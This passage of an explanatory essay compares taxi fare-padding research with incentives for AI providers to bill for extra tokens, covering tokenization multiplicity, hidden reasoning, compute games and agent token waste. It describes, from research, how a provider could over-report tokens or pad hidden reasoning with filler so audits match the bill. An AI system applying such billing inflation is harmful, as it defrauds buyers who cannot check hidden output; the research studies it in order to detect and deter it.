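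The more convincing evidence comes from metered trips alone, so it doesn't depend on comparing two airports. Liu, Vergara-Cobos and Zhou found that padding on these trips varied with the rate and with the chance of finding another passenger. Together with the flat-fare results, this strongly suggests that the price per mile causes some of the detours. It is much less certain how many of them a flat fare would remove on an otherwise identical route.

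### Where the base fare enters

In Liu and colleagues' model, the base fare affects detours only through the earnings a driver risks losing on the next trip. The expected loss is the chance of finding a passenger at the drop-off, multiplied by what a trip from there earns per minute and by the extra minutes the detour takes.

New York's tariff shows how much the base fare adds to that loss. At 12 miles an hour, a next trip of 1.67 miles, the average within Manhattan, earns about 80 cents a minute, of which 30 cents comes from the base fare. This example assumes that a passenger is certain to be waiting and ignores fuel.

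- On the way from the airport, the average detour of 0.7 miles earns $1.75 and takes half a minute, which costs the driver 40 cents in lost fares. Doubling the base fare to $5 would raise that cost to 55 cents, and the detour would still pay handsomely.
- In Manhattan traffic at 12 miles an hour, a one-mile detour earns $2.50 but takes five minutes, which costs $4.00 in lost fares. With no base fare, the cost would be $2.50 and the driver would break even.

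So the base fare can determine whether a detour is worthwhile for the driver on slow, busy streets, but it makes little difference on a fast road from the airport. That fits the Manhattan trips, where taxis and Uber cars both kept close to the distance that Uber's routing software recommended. The researchers write on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, that drivers in busy areas do best by completing many short trips and collecting the base fare each time. However, they didn't observe a change in the base fare, and a two-mile trip offers little room for a detour.

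A change in New York's taxi fleet came closer to isolating how drivers respond when the next passenger is harder to find. In August 2013 the city began licensing green taxis, which could pick people up on the street only outside central Manhattan, and by the following February there were 4,200 of them. The established yellow taxis kept the same tariff but had to compete for passengers in those outer areas. In *Face/Off*, Ahmadi (2023) studied more than 17 million matched yellow-taxi trips over 14 months around the launch. Trips became longer, with the largest increase on routes where yellow taxis faced the new competition at both ends. Flat-fare trips didn't change significantly, and neither did trips to and from office buildings, whose passengers tend to know the way. Trips to and from hotels lengthened more.

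The capacity argument predicts most of this, because a driver loses less by taking a detour when the next fare is harder to find. But the increase was largest where drivers faced competition at both pick-up and drop-off, and competition at pick-up shouldn't matter under that argument, because the passenger is already in the car. Ahmadi also found larger increases around shift changes and suggests that drivers were trying to reach an income target. A driver who is short of money late in the shift might pad the trip for that reason even if the next passenger were as easy to find as before.

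In a sample drawn from 200 million New York taxi rides, Rajgopal and White (2015) found more fraud on trips that ended where taxis may not pick up another passenger. A low chance of finding a next fare would explain this. Rajgopal and White instead argue that drivers justify the fraud to themselves as a way to escape a bad position that regulation has put them in. Both explanations predict more cheating on the same trips, so here too the location of the fraud can't show which is right.

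### What monitoring did at Uber

Uber's fare in New York was also a two-part tariff. UberX, its standard service, charged $2.55 plus $1.75 a mile and $0.35 a minute. The fixed part was five cents more than a taxi's, and Uber drivers also earned more by driving farther. Yet Liu and colleagues found that Uber drivers generally didn't detour. Uber cars drove no farther than taxis even on the JFK route, where Uber fares were metered and taxi fares were not, so metering alone doesn't seem to lead to detours.

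Uber passengers could follow the route on their phones, and they rated 73.5% of trips. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often for an inefficient route. Taxi passengers filed one complaint for every 6,356 trips. Tang calculates that fewer than 0.001% of taxi rides led to a penalty for an unreasonable route, and the maximum fine was $150. The expected fine per ride was therefore less than a fifth of a cent, far less than $1.75 on the meter.

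Monitoring did not prevent all detours. Uber temporarily raises its fares when demand is high, which it calls surge pricing, and its drivers took longer routes on metered airport trips at those times. Doubling the fare lengthened their trips by two to three percent relative to the matched taxis. Surge pricing multiplies the base fare along with the other charges, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the per-mile price, but it suggests that a high enough price can outweigh the fear of a bad rating. The ratings also had a drawback. Among Uber trips shorter than the matched taxi's, the shortest were the least likely to get a high rating. Liu and colleagues suspect that passengers distrust any departure from the navigation app's route, even one that saves distance.

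They also followed 1,892 drivers who moved from taxis to Uber. These drivers detoured on metered airport routes as taxi drivers in 2013, but showed little sign of doing so as Uber drivers by 2016. This largely rules out the explanation that Uber drivers detour less because honest people choose Uber.

The comparison doesn't separate monitoring from price, because both changed when drivers moved from taxis to Uber. At 30 miles an hour, an extra mile brought in $2.45 at UberX rates, of which Uber kept 20% to 30%. The driver therefore gained about $1.70 to $1.95, compared with $2.50 in a taxi. On LaGuardia trips, the reward for padding fell by a fifth to a third at the same time as monitoring improved. On JFK trips, the reward rose from zero, but the same drivers still didn't pad, which suggests that monitoring was the main reason padding fell.

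The city had removed driver identities from its 2016 taxi records, so the researchers couldn't check whether drivers who stayed with taxis had also become more honest. They found no such trend among 234 long-standing Uber drivers. One of the three authors worked for Uber, which supplied the Uber data.

### False charges in Athens

The evidence from New York is nearly all about detours. Ahmadi sets overcharging aside because the law requires drivers to charge what the meter shows and the city checks the meters regularly. In Athens, drivers both took detours and overcharged, and two field experiments measured these separately.

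In the first study, Balafoutas and colleagues sent three men on the same taxi trip, a minute or two apart, each with a hidden GPS logger. One named only the destination, in Greek. The second also said, in Greek, that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Over 174 rides in the 2011 version of the paper, the average trip was 12.9 kilometres, including a detour of 1 kilometre. According to Tang, the version published in 2013 gives a detour of 1.3 kilometres in a trip of 12.7. Detours were twice as long for the passengers who said they didn't know the city as for the one who only named the destination.

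Passengers who didn't know the way were exposed to detours (over-generation), but false charges (over-reporting) depended on whether they knew the price list. Drivers overcharged English speakers on 19% of rides and Greek speakers on 7%, presumably because Greek tariffs are the same nationwide and a Greek passenger would know them.

The second experiment, *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013), tested what happens when someone else pays the fare. Two women and two men took 256 rides in groups of four, all claiming not to know Athens and all asking for a receipt. Half of them added that they needed it to get reimbursed by their employer. This raised the rate of overcharging from 22.7% to 35.2% but had no measurable effect on detours. The total price rose by about 6.7%, although this result was only weakly significant. The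 increase in overcharging came almost entirely from the male passengers, who were overcharged on 37.5% of rides, up from 14%.

Balafoutas and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. A false charge takes none of the driver's time or fuel, and a passenger on expenses may not mind a higher price but still minds arriving late. This may matter for other services too, since a buyer whose employer pays the bill has less reason to check it.

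In 53 of the 74 cases of overcharging, drivers added a bogus or inflated flat surcharge, such as one for the airport, the port or the railway station. In another 10, they rounded the price up by more than 5%. The other 11 involved a tampered meter or the night rate in the daytime. On an average ride of 15.8 kilometres, charging the night rate of €1.19 a kilometre instead of the day rate of €0.68 would add about €8 to a correct fare of roughly €12.

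A lower rate per kilometre would have made those 11 frauds less profitable without changing the reward for the other 63. The theory that over-reporting pays whenever the unit price is positive is correct, but it covers only false units. A seller can also invent fixed charges, and shifting revenue from the per-kilometre rate to fixed fees does not prevent that.

The Athens drivers also collected a fixed fee for each trip, €1.19 in the second experiment, which should have encouraged quick trips. But the city had about 350 taxis for every 100,000 people, more than twice New York's rate for yellow cabs, and drivers often waited a long time for a passenger. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that a detour was generally far more profitable than taking the shortest route in the hope of collecting more fixed fees. Neither experiment shows what a different fee would have done, because all the passengers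 paid under the same tariff.

### The tariff nobody has tried

The closest parallel to the proposal that AI providers charge a higher fixed fee and a lower price per unit comes from China. In *How to Eliminate Detour Behaviors in E-hailing?*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied December 2018 trips in four cities on DiDi, a ride-hailing platform whose rates vary over the day. They estimated what a minute of detour was worth to a driver at different hours and compared it with the share of trips that included a detour.

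In Beijing, DiDi's per-kilometre rate was 2.15 yuan in the early hours and 1.45 in the afternoon, and cars moved faster at night. By the study's figures, a minute's detour earned the driver about 1.84 yuan after running costs in the early hours and 0.83 in the afternoon, not counting any fares missed. Detours were most common between two and five in the morning. Across the four cities, a linear fit to the payoff explained between 76% and 81% of the variation in the share of detours over the day.

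Tian and colleagues then calculated the tariff that would keep the average fare the same but lower the payoff to the point where the line predicts no detours. At every hour and in every city, that tariff had a higher base fare and a lower rate per kilometre, the same exchange as in the worked example with tokens.

It remains a calculation, since no driver worked under the new tariff. The line may also partly reflect other conditions in the small hours, when streets are empty and passengers may be tired or drunk and less likely to watch the route. If so, changing the tariff would remove fewer detours than the line implies.

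None of these studies reports what happened when a city raised the base fare and left the rate alone. New York's base fare was $2.50 in both the 2013 and the 2016 data. The theory predicts that such a change would have no effect on detours where drivers are idle, somewhat reduce them on slow streets with passengers waiting, and have no effect on invented surcharges. The evidence on rates and waiting passengers indirectly supports the first two predictions.

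Taxis are also a poor place to look for skimping, because a driver on the flat JFK fare still has to reach the passenger's address to be paid, and the passenger can see whether the car has arrived. The absence of detours on that route therefore shows how a fixed price works under favorable conditions, where the seller can't easily leave the job unfinished.

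## Can a provider bill for tokens the model never produced?

In Athens, a taxi driver who overcharged had to claim a false surcharge or tamper with the meter. An AI provider's over-reporting can be harder to notice, because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. The provider can deliver exactly what the model wrote and still bill for more tokens than the model produced.

### One text, many token counts

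A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a vocabulary, a fixed list that includes single characters, parts of words and common words. The vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same word. An eight-letter word has seven gaps between its letters, and each gap can be cut or left alone, so there are 128 ways to divide it. A division is a valid tokenization only if all its pieces are in the vocabulary.

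*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim it used four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists output at $50 per million tokens. At that price, the two extra tokens would bring in a hundredth of a cent.

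During training, a model sees each text split into tokens in one particular way, called the text's *canonical* tokenization, which anyone with the tokenizer can compute. When the model writes, it picks one token at a time and sometimes splits the text differently, so the same text can have different token counts even when the provider is honest. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. They gave models from five families the same translation, spell-checking and rephrasing requests 100 times each, and looked for answers with identical text but different token counts.

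One German translation of a sentence about a Brazilian river came to 26 tokens in one run and 28 in another, because the model split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. A user billed for the second run would pay 7.7% more for the same sentence. Among German texts with more than one count, the highest count was up to 15% above the lowest. In Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of the requests to one OpenAI model produced identical answers at different prices. The differences don't necessarily average out in longer texts, because when an OpenAI model split a word in a non-canonical way, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases.

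This can help a dishonest provider avoid detection. A buyer who recounts a single answer and finds two extra tokens can't tell whether they came from the model or from the billing system. Detection is easier over thousands of answers, because a provider that regularly over-reports would have a higher average than honest variation can explain.

### What a longer report earns

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco and colleagues) treats the sale of an answer as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) and pays under an agreed contract. The principal normally designs the contract to encourage honest work. Here the provider is the agent, but it sets the price and is the only party that sees which tokens the model generates.

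After the model has written an answer, the provider follows a reporting policy, a rule that turns the generated tokens into the tokens on the bill. Suppose the model generated g tokens and the provider reports r more. With p and c again as the price and cost of a token, let k be the cost of working out the false report. The provider's profit on the answer, which the paper calls its utility, is

p × (g + r) − c × g − k.

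Under the *truthful policy*, the provider reports exactly what the model generated. Both r and k are then zero, and the profit is (p − c) × g. Misreporting therefore changes the profit by

p × r − k.

If the buyer would accept any division of the text into tokens, k is practically zero and the provider earns the full price on every extra token, as in the earlier formula. The buyer gets nothing for the extra p × r, because the buyer cares about the text and not how it is split.

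As long as the buyer has the text, r is limited, because the provider can't report more tokens than the text has characters. English averages about four characters per token, so a provider that only split tokens could claim at most about four times the true count.

Competition may strengthen the incentive to overstate token counts. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, while a rival running the same model charges $8 but reports 12,500 tokens for every 10,000 it generates. Both collect ten cents for a 10,000-token answer, but the rival looks 20% cheaper on a price list. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that a provider could use this strategy to dominate the market. Their argument assumes buyers choose by price per token. A buyer who sent the same requests to both providers and compared the bills would find no saving, though equal bills wouldn't prove fraud.

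### Disclosing the model's probabilities

One possible safeguard is to make the provider disclose the probabilities the model used to generate the answer. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random. A common method called *top-p sampling* limits the draw to the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a set total, such as 0.95. With the probabilities disclosed, a buyer could dispute any reported token that fell outside this limited set.

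A provider facing this test can't expect to find the most profitable false report, which is the longest tokenization of the text in which every token passes. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Their proof starts from a hard problem, deciding whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once. They construct a hypothetical language model in which each point corresponds to a token. The model permits a token only if its point is linked to the previous one and hasn't been visited yet. For a specially chosen text, a tokenization with more than one token passes the test only if it traces a complete route. Anyone who could always find the longest passing tokenization could therefore solve the network problem.

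The theorem gives buyers less protection than it might seem to. It rules out a fast method that always finds the *best* false report, but a dishonest provider can settle for a merely profitable one. Artola Velasco and colleagues built a quick procedure that reports a longer tokenization only when it passes the test. They tried it on five small open models, with between one and eight billion parameters, using 600 prompts from a public chatbot platform. For the smallest Llama model, the gains depended heavily on the sampling threshold:

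| Sampling threshold | Extra tokens billed, at most | Increase in the provider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.2% | more than 10.5% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | up to 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.28% | up to 0.4% |

A higher threshold gives the model more candidates to choose from, so more false reports look plausible. These results also come from runs at a temperature of 1.3, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The procedure succeeded at temperatures above 1, which are common in creative writing, so the results are little evidence of what would happen with a model that runs at a low temperature to write code or answer factual questions. Artola Velasco and colleagues see no reason why proprietary models would behave differently, but they didn't test any.

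Disclosure also makes misreporting more expensive, because the provider has to run the false report through the model to see whether it would pass. Across the five models, this check used as much energy as generating between two and six tokens. For the smallest Llama model the figure was about 5.7 tokens, so the cost of the check, k, is about 5.7 times c, the cost of generating one token. Misreporting is then profitable only if the average number of extra tokens per answer, multiplied by the price per token, p, is higher than k.

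The answers were 200 to 300 tokens long. For a 250-token answer, the table's 11.2% at the 0.99 threshold is 28 extra tokens, and its 1.8% at the 0.95 threshold is 4.5. If tokens sell for $10 per million and cost $4 per million to produce, the provider needs about 2.3 extra tokens to cover the cost of the check, so misreporting is profitable at both thresholds. If the price falls to the marginal cost of $4, the provider needs 5.7 extra tokens, so misreporting is profitable only at the 0.99 threshold.

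Pricing at marginal cost can therefore deter small amounts of over-reporting if there is disclosure. Without it, k is practically zero, so over-reporting is profitable at any price above zero.

Most buyers don't have this kind of disclosure. Chatzi and colleagues found that the recent OpenAI, Google and Anthropic services they tested return the text and the token count but not the tokens themselves. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold the probabilities, since competitors could use them to learn how a model works. Even a provider that disclosed them could falsify them, or release a different tokenizer from the one it uses. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead, which would remove the gain from splitting visible text into more tokens, because a text has the same number of characters however it is tokenized.

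### Reasoning the buyer can't see

When the model's reasoning is hidden, the buyer has no text to recount, so the provider can report a larger number without finding a plausible way to split the text into tokens. The fourfold ceiling no longer applies, and the only firm limit is the maximum number of output tokens the buyer has set.

According to the *Thinking* page of Anthropic's developer documentation, current Claude models return no readable reasoning by default. A different model writes the optional summary, so the summary's length doesn't show how many tokens were billed. Customers can't switch reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

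Customers receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back on later turns so that the model can continue from it. The size of this copy might indicate roughly how much the model wrote. But customers can't read it, and a provider willing to invent tokens could also make the copy longer.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise states that its API doesn't show reasoning tokens. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights with three prompts. Depending on the prompt, the model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 hidden reasoning tokens per case, compared with 1,000 to 1,300 tokens of visible output. With one prompt, the reasoning summary was empty in half the cases.

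The hidden share is much larger on some other tasks. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by at least ten to one for OpenAI models on mathematics problems and for DeepSeek-R1 on several types of reasoning task.

Data from 2026 suggest the ratio is still high. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) calculated what benchmark runs would cost at late May 2026 prices. In the median run with a reasoning model, reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the cost, and the input and answer together made up the other 5.3%. Since reasoning and answer tokens had the same price, that run must have used at least about 18 reasoning tokens for every answer token.

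Benchmarks of this kind are harder than much everyday work. *Switchcraft* (2026) measured shorter tasks in which a model has to call the right software tool. On these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano averaged 206 reasoning tokens and 66 visible ones, a ratio of about three to one.

Suppose a model generates 18,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 1,000 tokens. A buyer who could count the visible text perfectly would verify only about 5% of the output. If the provider overstates the reasoning by 10%, it bills for 1,800 tokens that don't exist. To gain as much from the answer, it would have to report 2,800 tokens instead of 1,000, and anyone with the tokenizer could detect the error.

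The sums can be large for heavy users. Sun and colleagues mention one benchmark run in which OpenAI's o3 model used 111 million tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, that many tokens would cost $5,550, and a count 10% too high would add $555.

A provider that expects an audit might need to do more than report a higher token count. It could use what Sun and colleagues call adaptive inflation, mixing filler into the reasoning so that an auditor's token count matches the bill. If the model writes the filler, this is over-generation. If the provider pastes it in from elsewhere, it bills for tokens the model never generated and avoids nearly all the cost of generating them. This is economically much closer to over-reporting, so marginal-cost pricing is again a weak deterrent.

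### Would a provider take the risk?

The research on tokenization and hidden reasoning shows that providers have an incentive to over-report tokens and the means to do it, but not that any provider has done so. Misreporting would breach the provider's terms of service and could badly damage its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues respond to this objection that companies have taken such risks before when the incentives were strong, citing carmakers' falsified emissions data as an example. They add that the market includes a growing number of small providers with less reputation to lose.

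The emissions scandal shows that a well-known company may cheat, but not how likely an AI provider is to do so. The argument about small providers is more specific, but many of them host open models, whose tokenizers are public and whose reasoning the buyer can often read. The sellers with the least reputation at stake may therefore be the easiest to check, while buyers have to take more on trust from large developers that hide their models' reasoning.

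*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) audited 15 live services and found behaviour consistent with token inflation in seven. However, it looked for ways a provider can make the output itself longer, which is different from reporting a false count.

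## Why might a model or agent generate more tokens than a task needs?

Over-generation is harder to blame on anyone than over-reporting is, because the bill can still be accurate. A model may write more than a task needs because the provider profits from it, because of how its developer trained it, or because the user described the task badly.

### When providers choose how hard the model works

In *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues study the profit motive by itself. Test-time compute is the computing used to answer a request rather than to train the model. A provider can increase it by having the model reason for longer, or by generating several answers and returning the best.

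In their model, each provider picks a level of compute for a type of task. More compute gives better answers on average, but it costs both the provider and the user more. Users compare providers by value, which is the quality of the answers, measured in dollars, minus the price. In the simplest version, every user goes to the provider with the highest value. A provider's profit is its share of the users multiplied by its margin (price minus cost). The researchers assume that this margin grows with compute, which is true whenever the price per token is above the cost per token.

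In one example of the problem, two providers can each run their model in a low or a high mode. Both charge 25% above cost, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the user. Total surplus is the user's value plus the provider's profit.

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's value | Profit if chosen | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
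| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

The user chooses provider 1 whichever mode it runs, because provider 2 can't offer more than $0.375 of value. Provider 1 therefore runs the high mode, which raises its profit from $0.0625 to $0.25 but lowers total surplus from $1.15 to $0.80. The 20 extra points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to the user, but they cost $0.75 to produce and add almost $0.94 to the price.

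Unlike the buyer of a credence good, this user knows the accuracy and price of everything on offer. The waste is possible because provider 1 offers only one mode at a time and has no close rival. If provider 2 could offer $0.60 of value, provider 1 would have to run the low mode to keep the user. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove more generally that if users always take the best offer, the provider that can offer the most value wins all of them. It then raises its compute to the highest level that still beats its closest rival's best offer. A provider far ahead of its rivals can therefore waste the most compute.

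The example also depends on the fixed 25% markup. If provider 1 could set a separate price for this task, it could charge just under $1.025 in the low mode without losing the user to provider 2, for a profit of about $0.775. In the high mode it could charge just under $1.425, for a profit of about $0.425. It would therefore choose the low mode and charge a higher markup. In the example, provider 1 gains from over-generation because it can't raise its price instead. That constraint seems realistic for a developer that publishes one price per token for every kind of task, but less so for a vendor that negotiates each contract.

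### How large is the loss?

The researchers also simulated markets, using measurements from real models. In one market, nine providers each ran a small Llama or Qwen model on a set of school mathematics problems. A provider could have its model write up to 64 answers to each problem, charge for all of them and return the one a scoring model rated highest. Token prices came from a public list of hosting companies, and the researchers again assumed a 25% margin. Providers took turns adjusting their compute until none could gain from another change.

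At that point, the largest possible surplus was 1.19 times what the market produced, which is the basis for the paper's finding that such markets are up to 19% inefficient. As a share of the largest possible surplus, the loss was 16%. Providers had settled on 16 answers per problem, compared with 2 under the auction proposed as a remedy.

For reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%. That market had three providers, and the researchers couldn't set the length of the reasoning directly, so they sorted each model's answers into five groups by length. They also discarded answers that ran past 2,048 tokens or contained almost no reasoning, which left only 58.5% of the total. The estimate therefore excludes the longest reasoning, where waste seems most likely.

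The 19% figure also depends heavily on the value of an answer, which the simulation set at $0.008. The paper describes this as the value of one percentage point of accuracy, but the user values it reports, about $0.007 per problem or less, only make sense if $0.008 is the value of a correct answer. The average user in the simulated market paid $0.0012 per problem, or 15% of that value. If a correct answer were worth a dollar, the same needless computing would hardly affect the total surplus. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the incentive can survive competition than of how much it costs buyers in practice.

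### What if tokens sell at cost?

If the price per token equals the marginal cost, the margin is zero at every level of compute and the assumption behind the result no longer holds. Provider 1 earns nothing in either mode, so it has no reason to prefer either one, or to serve the user at all.

If provider 1 charges its cost plus a fixed fee F for each task, it makes a profit of F per task in either mode. It then has a reason to choose the mode that attracts the most users, which is the one with the highest quality minus cost and therefore the largest total surplus. In the example, the low mode is worth $1.15 − F to the user and the high mode $0.80 − F.

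If users always take the best offer and the fixed fee F is small, provider 1 wins them in both modes and still has no reason to prefer either. It prefers the low mode if some users choose less predictably, because better value then attracts more of them. It also prefers the low mode if it can set F itself, because it can charge 35 cents more in that mode before losing the user to provider 2. The logic is the same as in Oi's tariff, except that the seller chooses the quantity instead of the buyer. This reasoning requires users who can judge how accurate each mode is, and buyers often can't when the model's reasoning is hidden.

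### When the user sets the budget

Users in the compute game can only take or leave what a provider offers. In the model by Gundogan and colleagues, they can also choose the number of reasoning tokens for themselves. With r reasoning tokens, the chance of a correct answer is

D + A × (1 − e^(−b × r)),

where D is the accuracy without any reasoning, A is the most that reasoning can add, and b determines how soon the gains run out. Gundogan and colleagues fitted this curve to two open models on five benchmarks. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, the fitted curve reaches half of the possible gain after about 260 tokens on school mathematics problems, but only after about 6,100 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The right budget therefore varies enormously between tasks.

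Let v be the value of a correct answer to the user, p the price per token, and w what it costs the user to wait for one more token. The user's best budget is the point at which another token is worth exactly what it costs:

v × A × b × e^(−b × r) = p + w.

The left side falls as r grows, so there is only one such point. If even the first token is worth less than p + w, the best budget is zero.

The default token budget matters only when changing it is inconvenient, because a user who could change it without effort would always switch to the budget that suits them best. When changing it takes effort, the user keeps any default whose drawbacks are smaller than the trouble of changing it.

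If changing the default token budget is slightly inconvenient, users may accept many more tokens than they would choose. Just past the best budget, another token is worth almost as much as it costs, so the user's losses build up slowly. In one of the paper's illustrations, the convenience of keeping the default is worth 2% of the value of a correct answer. The paper's parameters imply that a user on the competition problems would choose about 1,800 reasoning tokens but would accept a default of about 4,200 rather than change it. The provider in the model sets the default at that upper limit.

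The provider's default was higher than the user's own choice on all five benchmarks. On two of them, users would have bought no reasoning if they had chosen. The accuracy and speed figures were measured, but Gundogan and colleagues chose the values for prices, costs and convenience, so the size of the gap is only illustrative.

In their model, a provider that sells tokens at cost still sets the longest default the user will accept. The provider benefits from accurate answers as well as from token sales, because accuracy helps its reputation and keeps customers. Each extra token makes the answer slightly more accurate, and the user covers its cost. The provider sets a shorter default only if it loses money on each token, and chooses the shortest acceptable one if it loses enough. In the compute game, a provider selling at cost is indifferent to how many tokens it generates. Which model is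 more realistic depends on how much a provider gains from looking accurate, and AI developers that compete on benchmark scores probably gain a good deal.

### How much reasoning is needless?

Several studies have measured needless reasoning, which researchers call overthinking. A common method is to cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and have it answer from what it has written so far. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses this method to find the earliest point where accuracy peaks, and counts all later reasoning as excess. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that continues after a correct answer from reasoning that replaces it with a wrong one. Under per-token billing, the buyer pays for the extra reasoning in both cases.

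*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that in five open reasoning models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer.

A provider could not necessarily have saved half the tokens, because nobody can tell, when an answer first appears in the reasoning, whether the model will later change it, and some of the text that follows is checking. Min and colleagues built a tool to find out how much of the reasoning could safely be cut. A small separate model flags reasoning steps that repeat the one before. The main model then gives trial answers, and the tool stops the reasoning if those answers agree and the model assigns them a high probability. Across five difficult mathematics and science benchmarks, the tool cut token use by an average of 26.2% without lowering accuracy.

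Cruder methods did much worse. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, stopping as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed cut tokens by 91%, but accuracy fell from 82% to 23%. Instructing the model to stay within a word limit cut tokens by 56%, and accuracy fell to 54%. The 26% figure is therefore a better estimate of how much reasoning a provider could remove from these models than the range of 41% to 52%, which includes tokens that are needless only in hindsight.

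Models may waste more tokens on easy questions. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, with very little gain in accuracy. Some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. Restated questions, stock caveats and compliments can also pad the visible answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how far a reply exceeds the shortest sufficient answer.

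*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research organization Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Reasoning models also solve harder problems, so much of this growth may be useful, and the trend alone is weak evidence of padding.

### Where an agent's tokens go

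Agents use far more tokens than single answers do. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software faults. When the same model worked on the same fault, the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases the difference was thirtyfold.

Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, but spending more than that didn't reliably improve it. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. For the less efficient models, about half of all file operations repeated an earlier operation on the same file. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews this research, also reports that failed attempts cost more than successful ones and that some agents keep generating text after they have a working solution.

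Difficulty explains only part of the variation in token use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a person would need to fix each fault, and found a rank correlation of 0.32. Nearly 7% of the faults expected to take under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average fault expected to take an hour or more.

The differences between models were more consistent. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 faults that all eight could fix as on the 100 that none could. Bai and colleagues conclude that token use is largely a characteristic of the model. The models differed most when they were failing. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the faults that none could fix than on those that all could, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.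 Agents seem unable to tell reliably when to give up.

Most of the cost came from input, because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the total input after k steps is

2,000 × k × (k + 1) ÷ 2.

Thirty steps use a total of 930,000 input tokens and forty use 1.64 million, so a third more steps increases the input by about three-quarters. Lower prices for cached text reduce the charge, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading cached text was still the largest part of the cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

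A vendor that sends the model plenty of context isn't necessarily padding, because cutting the wrong text can raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text returned by an agent's tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to try to recover what was missing.

Buyers cause some of the expense. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token spending by 29.7%, with an increase on every task tested. In *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (2026), Cox reports on leaked audio in which the head of agentic AI strategy at Accenture, a consulting company, said that non-engineers accounted for much of its token use. One common use was turning PDF files into presentation slides. These employees don't pay the bill, so they have little reason to avoid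 trivial or badly specified requests. Their employer's token count may rise quickly even if every seller is honest.

### Why training can produce long answers

A model doesn't receive any of the money from its tokens, so the seller's revenue can affect the length of its answers only if someone's decision connects the two. Training is the most obvious place for such a connection, but researchers have found that training can produce long answers for technical reasons unrelated to revenue.

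Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer's *advantage* measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. The training formula divides the advantage by the answer's length, which spreads it evenly over the tokens.

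If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1 and training divides it by the answer's length, each token carries a penalty of 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer but only 0.00025 in a 4,000-token answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this leads models to prefer longer answers when they are wrong, and that it may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers kept growing during training. The paper found the same division by length in several open-source programs for PPO, an older training method.

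Correct answers have the opposite effect, because a short one concentrates the reward on fewer tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two effects roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias isn't very significant. According to the paper, answers get longer when the model fails often and shorter when it succeeds often, and a related method, GSPO, tends to make them shorter. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disputes the per-token penalty explanation, but its own proof also concludes that GRPO favours longer answers when the advantage is negative. The size of the bias is unsettled and probably depends on how hard the training problems are for the model.

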